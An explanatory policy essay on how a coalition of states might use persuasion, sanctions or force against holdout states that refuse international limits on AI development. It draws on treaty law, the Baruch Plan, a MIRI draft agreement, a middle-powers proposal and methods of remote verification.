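# Compelling holdout states to accept limits on dangerous technologies: persuasion, sanctions and force

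## Why states outside an agreement are a problem

A holdout state is one that has not accepted an international agreement's limits on a technology, either because it never joined or because it has withdrawn. The agreement's parties are the states it legally binds, and they form a coalition when they act together to enforce the limits. Most treaties survive a few holdouts, but a treaty might not if the technology it limits could cause a worldwide catastrophe from inside a single country. Some draft treaties of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI) now list what the parties may do to a state that refuses, from trade restrictions to armed attack.

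No government has adopted a treaty of this kind for AI. The arguments about such a treaty rest on drafts, on older agreements about nuclear weapons, chemicals and the environment, and on law and moral philosophy.

### Dangers that depend on the least careful actor

For some dangerous technologies, a coalition cannot rely on its members' restraint alone, because one state outside it can keep the total risk as high as before. Carbon emissions are different, since a cut by one country slightly reduces warming whatever its neighbours do. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that ten states each run a project with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^10, or about 9.6 per cent. If nine states close their projects but the tenth hurries and lets its own risk rise to 10 per cent, the world is slightly worse off than before, and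 the nine have given up whatever they hoped to gain.

Writers on catastrophic risk usually attribute this structure to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that the developer will lose control of the system and that it will then act against everyone, not only the country that built it. An engineered pathogen is the best-grounded case, since natural pandemics already cross borders within weeks. Self-replicating nanotechnology, molecular machines that would copy themselves from surrounding material, is the most speculative because nobody has built it.

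The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a single incautious AI project outside an agreement could undo the benefit of every party's restraint. Partial membership also slows down the careful developers while the reckless ones carry on. It wouldn't help much for the leading country to stop alone, since the country in second place would catch up and continue.

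A holdout can do damage even if it isn't racing to build superintelligence. Parties have to pay to monitor it, and the expense is hardest on small countries with little intelligence apparatus, which makes them slower to join. A dishonest party could hide forbidden research in the holdout's territory. The holdout's companies, free of the costs of compliance, can undercut companies inside the coalition, which then lobby their own governments against membership. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of researchers who move there could matter. And if the holdout's engineers find ways to train the same system with fewer chips, a limit based on counting chips becomes weaker for everyone. The MIRI team thinks a state with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage in this way, though it offers no calculation.

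How much this matters depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, and researchers disagree widely about that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same institute, describes loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and human extinction as the likely result. Most of the field is less sure. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Philosophers call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

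Disagreement about how dangerous AI is gives us a reason to expect holdouts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that no government would refuse a ban if it understood the threat, because no government wants to die. They make this argument on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* They allow one exception, a leader who believed that AI offered a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and who might be reckless enough to try. They think those odds are badly mistaken. But the median surveyed researcher puts the chance of killing everyone at roughly 5 per cent, so a government could take that gamble after listening to respectable advisers.

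### The consent rule

A coalition cannot bind holdout states by declaring that its treaty applies to the whole world. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code of treaty law, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning any state that is not a party, "without its consent". For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the treaty's parties intend to create them and that the third state expressly accept them in writing. The consent rule is much older than the Convention, and lawyers have a Latin maxim for it, which says that agreements neither harm nor benefit outsiders. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary on the Convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute.

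A treaty's rule can come to bind states that never joined the treaty, mainly by becoming customary international law, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. Customary law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. For example, the United States signed the Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but treats many of its provisions as binding custom. A rule usually needs time and wide agreement to become custom, and a coalition that faces a fast-moving technology may have neither.

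Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed it is not yet a party, although it must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was procured by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter, so a treaty would be void if a coalition unlawfully bombed a holdout until it signed. By its wording, the article covers only force and not consent won with tariffs or offers of aid, which is one reason to try those first.

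### Four kinds of outsider

The countries often grouped together as "rogue states" are in different positions, and what a coalition may lawfully do about each one depends on its position.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test angered much of the world but did not violate the NPT, because India had never agreed to it. States that never joined an agreement are the clearest examples of holdouts, and the hardest for a coalition to make a legal case against.

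A party in breach has accepted a treaty's limits and broken them, so strictly it is not a holdout. The MIRI team puts Iran in this category, describing it as a state that seeks nuclear weapons while it belongs to the NPT. Iran denies that it wants a bomb, but in June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found it in breach of its inspection duties. The other parties to a treaty can insist that such a state comply, demand inspections and use whatever penalties the treaty provides. If it provides none, they can turn to general treaty law. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets them respond to a serious breach by suspending or ending the treaty, in whole or in part. That works for a trade deal, but with a ban on a catastrophic technology it would free other states to race for the technology too.

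North Korea belonged to the NPT, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Lawyers still argue over whether it withdrew properly, but the NPT does let a state leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state that withdraws keeps whatever it acquired as a member. In AI this could be a great deal, because the coalition would probably include the countries that own most of the world's advanced chips. The MIRI draft therefore keeps some obligations in force during and after a withdrawal.

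The remaining case is a private group, such as a company, a sect or a few researchers with money, working on some state's territory. Treaties of this kind bind only states, so the host state has to pass and enforce a domestic law to restrict the group. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, killed commuters on the Tokyo subway with sarin made in its own plant, though the Japanese government did not want such weapons made. Before responding to a private AI project, a coalition has to know whether the host government is sponsoring it, has failed to notice it, or lacks the means to stop it, because threatening a government makes sense only if it could stop the work.

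### Deterrence, compellence and two kinds of force

Deterrence means threatening a penalty so that a state does not begin something. The threat of a fine for parking outside a fire station is a deterrent. Compellence means threatening or imposing a penalty so that a state stops or changes what it is already doing. Clamping a car's wheel until the driver pays is a form of compellence.

The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and he thought it was usually harder to achieve than deterrence. A state that gives in to deterrence only has to keep doing nothing, and can claim that it never meant to act, whereas one that gives in to compellence has to reverse itself in front of its own public and its rivals. It also has no reason to comply unless it believes that the pressure will then end. A coalition therefore usually has an easier task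 if it acts before a state has bought its chips, when the state needs only to be deterred. Once the state has a data centre running and has told its citizens that the project is a matter of national pride, the coalition has to compel it.

Force against a holdout state can be pre-emptive or preventive. Pre-emptive force answers an attack that someone believes is about to happen, as when a man shoves away a drunk who is swinging a bottle at him. Preventive force answers a danger that may arise later, as if the same man had broken into the drunk's house a week earlier and taken all the bottles. Most people excuse the shove but not the burglary, and international law leans the same way. A strike on a holdout's half-built data centre would be preventive, but writers on AI often call it pre-emptive, which makes it sound easier to justify than it is.

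### How force entered the AI debate

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, recommended that states be ready, as a last resort, to take "preemptive action" against a country about to endanger everyone, even if that meant violating its sovereignty. His example was nanotechnology, in a world where destructive replicators are easier to build than defences against them. The paper discussed AI separately, as one of many dangers.

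Bostrom returned to the problem with a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it, and humanity cannot put a ball back. If the urn contains a black ball, he argued, the world may need much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance among them, since any state can currently decline to cooperate.

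Both papers had mostly academic readers, but Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME reached a far larger public. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had just published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He also accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Many readers took this for a call to violence. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing how states enforce a treaty, and that he opposed private attacks.

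By 2025 the idea had appeared in policy documents. Barnett and Scher compared a coordinated halt with a world in which rival states restrain each other by threatening sabotage, and preferred the halt. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* repeats that military force may be required against a state determined to go ahead, and urges governments to say so clearly in advance so that nobody miscalculates. The MIRI Technical Governance Team then drafted treaty language for the idea, with measures that escalate to the destruction of hardware.

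In 23 years the idea went from a philosopher's hypothetical to a numbered article. But much of the later development took place inside one institute, MIRI, whose staff drafted the agreement and included Yudkowsky, Soares, Barnett and Scher. The change is therefore not evidence that governments are beginning to accept the idea.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, no state had accepted a binding international limit on how capable an AI system it may build. The United States openly opposed one. In September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At home he preferred promises to binding rules, and that same month he hosted technology executives who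 accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to Arab48's *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى رقابة دولية مستقلة على مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

In late September, Washington and Beijing announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

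Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent claimed they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This restricts military use of AI but does not limit what laboratories build. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips.

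Other governments have gone further, at least in writing. Earlier in November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered signatures for a Paris Call on AI safety, which the Dutch government published as a "diplomatic statement" titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked strong enforcement. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron later suggested that companies should have to accept the principles before entering markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If adopted, this requirement would be a small trade penalty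 for staying outside.

In the most recent appeal, made in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on a common framework for AI risks within a year. He wants compatible national approaches rather than a single world rulebook. The Berliner Zeitung article *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

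The MIRI team expects the United States and China to be among the founders of a coalition, because they lead in AI and because other countries depend on them for trade and technology. But as of late 2026, they are among the states that a coalition would most need to persuade.

### State H

The later examples use a less daunting, invented holdout called State H. It is a mid-sized country without nuclear weapons that has not accepted the coalition's limits. It owns 50,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that went on sale in 2022. Like nearly every country, it cannot manufacture replacements.

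Fifty thousand chips is a modest number beside the largest American clusters, but it is enough to worry about. Training runs are usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, they use, each a single step of arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training, so all of H's chips working together could perform roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. At that rate, State H could do as much computation in twelve days as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the most capable public model of early 2023 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI).

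## Writing the enforcement rules in advance

State H does not break any promise by owning 50,000 chips. If a coalition wants to control what H does with them, its members must agree on six things beforehand: which act they forbid, how much proof they require, who decides whether a state has committed the act, in what order they will apply pressure, when they will stop, and how a member may leave. Governments that put these questions off until a crisis will have to negotiate while the training run is under way, when each already knows which answers suit it.

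### The Baruch Plan

Diplomats first tried to write such rules in 1946, for nuclear weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Most of the technical design came from a report overseen by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The report relied on warning. If a state seized the authority's plants on its soil, other states would know and have time to respond before it had a bomb.

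Baruch thought warning was too weak, so he added punishment. He listed five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb, seizure of one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted states to fix the penalties in advance and exempt them from the Security Council veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the Council's five permanent members can block an enforcement decision, even one against itself.

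The Soviet Union refused. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and then work out controls. Under Baruch's timetable the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. Washington could also count on a majority in most UN votes, so Moscow saw a Security Council without a veto as a body that could lawfully order a war against it. Stalin disliked foreign inspectors and already had his own bomb project. In December the Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

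Historians still argue about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan. Acheson had objected to the punishment clause from the start because he thought punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war, whatever the voting rules were. Abolishing the veto would have helped only if the Soviet Union, the state most likely to use it, had agreed to give it up.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), some writers want to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly like the one Baruch proposed for atomic energy, and they face some of the obstacles that stopped his plan.

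### Limits without penalties

An early draft treaty for AI avoided Baruch's problem by leaving out punishment. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The treaty would take effect once two states ratified it. Each party would rehearse emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run on its own territory.

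Miotti's text has no clause on sanctions or force against a state. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means and report any suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. A report about an American or Chinese laboratory would therefore go to a body where that laboratory's government holds a veto.

### What the MIRI draft forbids

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead put the penalties in the text of their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for that before the system exists, and afterwards it may be too late. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but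 nobody can reliably predict them before training, so they limited computation instead.

Article IV divides training runs into three bands. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are illegal. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, since many are free to download and nobody can recall them. The 10^24 limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they already had.

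Article V supports these limits by controlling chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) has to be in a declared site open to monitoring, and parties get 120 days to move their chips there. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the 40 per cent efficiency typical of real training, the 10^24 run would take five years. State H's 50,000 chips could finish it in 14 hours at the same efficiency. If H joined and then tried to escape monitoring by splitting its chips into clusters small enough to be exempt, it would need more than 3,000 sites, and Article V forbids splitting clusters for that purpose.

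Under Article II, the coalition assumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is meant to create superintelligence. The coalition therefore does not have to prove intent, which it could rarely do. But the assumption would also cover a ministry that trained an oversized translation model without permission, and could expose the country to attack even if nobody there wanted a superintelligence. Article IV reduces this danger by allowing exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, if the state asks first.

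What is forbidden can also change after a state has joined. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what previously took about 8 × 10^25. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms. It also lets the head of the coalition's technical body change the thresholds immediately in urgent cases, and these changes can last up to 30 days without approval from above.

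### Who decides

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. They could add other members later. All the Council's proactive decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed on them, so a third country that joined would accept in advance whatever changes Washington and Beijing later made. Both governments would also have to approve every medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition, in writing, through on-site inspectors.

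MIRI's staff have also published a version that reads much more like a UN treaty. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members that the parties elect. It takes most decisions by majority. A new international agency reviews medium-sized training runs, which may normally go ahead if it hasn't replied within 30 days.

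Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council by arguing that no agreement is viable without the United States and China, and that a small body can change the rules quickly. But a two-member Council brings back the veto that Baruch tried to remove. Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaint can go to the Council, which may order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Article III makes no exception to the consensus rule for a member whose own conduct is in question, so either country could apparently block any finding against itself. On the 15-member Council, a majority could outvote either of them. The smaller Council is probably more realistic, since neither country is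 likely to join a body that could authorise an attack on it, and Moscow refused similar terms in 1946.

Only parties have a right to this procedure, so State H, as a holdout, is owed neither the 36 hours nor the five days. The drafters concede that the five-day deadline may need to be shorter. In five days, H's chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the forbidden amount.

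### Acting first and answering afterwards

Article XII covers what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Any party may take one alone if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the limits. The target doesn't have to be a party. The draft doesn't define credible evidence, and no other body has to confirm it before the party acts. The Council may recommend protective actions under Article XI, but a party can act without a recommendation.

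The article does put the measures in order. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Steps such as trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first. But this order doesn't apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". If a state can cross the line in 14 hours, a party could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

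The Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can apply the penalties in Article XI, including sanctions on the attacker. By then the data centre may already be destroyed, and an attacker that sits on the Council may be able to block the finding. In the website's version of *Article XII*, the Council must also report to a conference of all the parties, which at least gives smaller states a hearing. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a much stricter scheme in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), with review both before and after an attack.

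One argument for letting a party act alone is that a consensus requirement would let a holdout's patron on the Council delay a strike until the training run had finished. Scher and colleagues also admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its own security requires. They hope the deadlines in Article XI are short enough that parties will wait for a ruling. That hope is reasonable when the suspect is a party to the agreement, but when the suspect is a holdout, the article provides hardly any procedure that could slow an attacker down.

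Article XII calls these actions pre-emptive and bases them on the right of self-defence, but many of them would be preventive. An imminent intention to start forbidden work is different from an imminent attack, and the work might take years to produce anything dangerous. The parties also promise not to treat a protective action as aggression if it meets the article's conditions. It is doubtful whether they can lawfully agree to that, and the promise cannot bind State H or its allies outside the agreement.

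The rules for stopping an enforcement action are more careful than the rules for starting one. The attacker must publish a statement that names the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory, change the government or take resources. It must end the action once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, once the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat has abated. These rules make compellence more likely to work on State H because it could end the pressure by handing over its chips, without waiting for a vote. However, the surrender clause is loose, because surrender may also involve "sufficient safeguards" against forbidden research, and an attacker could keep adding to what counts as sufficient.

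### Why the threat is written down

Many arms-control treaties don't mention bombing violators, and leave governments to draw their own conclusions. Scher and colleagues considered doing the same, but decided to make the threat explicit because they regard it as central to the agreement and think it works better if every government knows exactly what it would face. They have in mind leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them and who would not be moved by warnings about extinction. They also argue that a written clause, unlike an unwritten threat, can include limits on force.

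MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement presents it as a way to avert military conflict, since it gives states other ways to deal with a suspected project: verification, a process for disputes and an orderly way to leave. That is plausible when the suspected state has joined the agreement. Most of those alternatives are missing in State H's case, so averting conflict there depends on State H believing the threat.

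An explicit threat also has drawbacks if nobody carries it out. In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and he did not strike. The threat still helped produce a deal between Washington and Moscow under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile. But international inspectors later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. An AI coalition would have to enforce a red line measured in FLOP, which the public would find much harder to understand than a sarin attack.

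### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft has no end date. Article XV lets a party withdraw on the same grounds as the NPT does, but under much stricter conditions. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, rather than the NPT's three, and show during that year that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes sending its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Council approves, or destroying them under supervision.

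If State H joined and later changed its mind, it would therefore have to give up all 50,000 chips during its last year as a party. It could still face force after withdrawing, because Article XV keeps a former party subject to protective actions if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. The article also notes that cooperation during the notice period helps the coalition avoid using Article XII, which implicitly threatens a state that keeps its chips.

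This gives a hesitating government odd incentives, because it could be attacked whether it joins, stays out, or joins and then leaves. By joining, it gains lawful, supervised access to AI chips and a procedure for answering accusations. A state that already has chips may reasonably fear that leaving later would be harder than staying out from the start.

Scher and colleagues accept that written rules may not restrain a determined state, since sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the text. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Countries could also keep their most important AI hardware in a third country, where the others could confiscate it. Each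 measure would make withdrawal less useful without requiring an attack, provided the coalition set it up before the dispute began.

### When the limits should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None of them defined success and then ended once states had achieved it. They mostly set out what happens when a member wants to leave a treaty before its goal is met.

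Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. These would cover catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI that escapes control. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. The MIRI draft has reviews every three years but no expiry, and suggests lifting the limits only after years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

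A government that doubts the danger is more likely to accept a five-year term, because it isn't committing itself for decades. But a holdout could also wait for the term to end. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed limit to lapse could spend the time preparing for a burst of work afterwards. State H could do the same, and could argue meanwhile that it would be foolish to dismantle its data centre for rules that might soon expire.

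Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, a third of MIRI's period, because the two proposals differ in how they expect a holdout to affect the agreement. Finke imagines a lagging country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the holdout could be ready before a party was free to respond by building more powerful AI itself. In MIRI's scheme, the coalition would respond to the same news by putting pressure on the holdout and perhaps attacking it, and the long notice period gives the coalition time to remove the chips of a country that withdraws.

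State H is a hard case for Finke's calculation because its data centre already exists. A four-month notice period would be far too long for the parties to stay ahead of it. A shorter period would help, but it would also make the agreement easier to abandon over a rumour about a holdout's progress. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

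Even that would not completely rule out withdrawal. Finke points to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in narrow conditions allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. He suggests that a holdout on course to overtake the parties might qualify as such a change. A holdout can therefore threaten the agreement without attacking anyone, by giving members a defensible reason to leave.

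### A coalition without the superpowers

The MIRI design needs the United States and China to agree first, but another proposal from late 2025 assumes they won't. It is meant for middle powers such as Germany, South Korea or Brazil, which have some economic weight but no real chance of winning a race to superintelligence. At present their best option may be to side with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins. They would still share the risk of extinction if the winner lost control of its AI. Under the proposal, they would instead band together and pressure all other countries, including the superpowers.

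The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Nobody would have to impose penalties before then, so the first country to sign wouldn't face an angry superpower alone. The European Union and India together would have met both thresholds in 2024, with roughly 21 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and 23 per cent of the population. But the United States and China had about 43 per cent of output combined, so a coalition that only just met the thresholds would be threatening two countries whose combined economies were about twice the size of its own.

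The coalition's members would start with controls on trade in AI goods and services. They would also agree on red lines for AI research done outside a system of verification, and attach a penalty to each: tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose the penalty together as soon as a state crossed a line. A superpower would know in advance the penalty for crossing each line, and if it retaliated, the whole coalition would share the damage. Each new member would make it harder to stay outside, until one superpower might join to isolate the other.

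The last measure is military. Members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence even against a superpower. The drafters justify this by arguing that once a country has automated the main steps of AI research, its lead can only grow, and nobody will be able to restore the balance later as the Soviet Union did with its own bomb. If they are wrong, the case for striking early is much weaker. The threat would also be hard to make credible. A coalition of the EU and India would have two nuclear-armed members, France and India, each with far fewer warheads than the United States.

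One critic objected that a superpower such as the United States could press the coalition's members one by one and make it attractive for each to leave early. It could offer Japan lower tariffs on cars, for example, or remind Poland that the United States guarantees its borders. Acting together spreads the harm from retaliation across the coalition, but it doesn't stop members from making separate deals.

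The drafters agreed that this was a real weakness and said they had not had time to deal with it in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for members who defect, but said the coalition would ultimately depend on leaders who were deeply convinced of the danger. They argued that a president who thinks even the best outcome of the race is permanent American domination, with his own state effectively dismantled, will be hard to buy off. That is probably true, but few governments saw the race that way in late 2026, and elections could replace those that did.

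The same critic argued that a superpower whose leaders expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to build it first. The drafters largely agreed with this too, and said it was why they included the right of self-defence. They hoped sanctions would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers became more serious about military deterrence.

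The middle-powers proposal deals mainly with how to pressure outsiders and borrows its verification from schemes such as MIRI's, so it answers some of the six design questions in less detail.

| Design question | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Middle-powers proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unapproved training above 10^22, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and restricted research | Dangerous AI research outside a verification system, divided by a series of red lines |
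| Proof required | "Credible evidence", undefined; the coalition presumes that unauthorised work beyond the limits aims at superintelligence | Evidence that a state has crossed a red line; verification borrowed from a scheme such as MIRI's |
| Who decides | A US-China Council, by consensus; any single party may use force before the Council reviews it | Members, who settle the penalties in advance and impose them together |
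| Order of measures | Diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or attack; parties may skip steps in an emergency | Export controls, targeted sanctions, embargoes, economic isolation; self-defence in extreme cases |
| Conditions for stopping | Certified end of the work, verified surrender or destruction of chips, or the attacker's own decision that the threat has abated | Mainly entry into the verification system, which the penalties are meant to bring about |
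| Terms of exit | 12 months' notice and removal or destruction of large chip clusters; exposure to force continues | Heavy penalties for defectors, which the drafters suggested after the first version |

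## Establishing what a holdout is doing

Both proposals make penalties depend on evidence that a state has crossed a line or is about to. When the suspect is a party to the agreement, inspectors can collect much of that evidence on site. State H has no duty to let them in, so the coalition has to work out from abroad what H is doing with its 50,000 chips.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect from a distance than AI training runs. An underground explosion shakes the ground, and Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, gives the worldwide network of test-ban sensors as an example of verification that needs no access. A training run produces no comparable signal, so the coalition would have to infer what a holdout is doing from heat, electricity use, invoices, intercepted messages and people willing to talk.

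### Satellites and electricity

A large AI data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because its chips give off so much heat. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group recognises such sites by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. In early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and should find more. But Epoch AI also relies on building permits, company statements and local news. Most of the sites in its database are in the United States, and a secretive government would publish much less of this information.

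*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw. Data centres of that size need large cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of an image-sorting program, which detected every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample, so governments may be able to detect smaller sites with other methods.

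State H's chips would draw about 50 megawatts, so the coalition would probably find the building if they were all in one place. It would learn much less about what was inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with their owners' announcements and found some discrepancies. Images are therefore useful for checking official claims, but they cannot show the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can even distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared cameras might show that the building is in use, since constantly running chips keep it at a steady temperature, but a photograph could not disprove a claim that H was using it to store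 tax records and stream films.

Electricity records have the same weakness. An AI data centre, unlike an office, draws a high, steady load day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have counted 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The coalition would also need H's power company to hand over the records, which H's government could forbid.

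### Sales records

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so investigators can often follow the chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is twenty times State H's stock, but it puts a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster.

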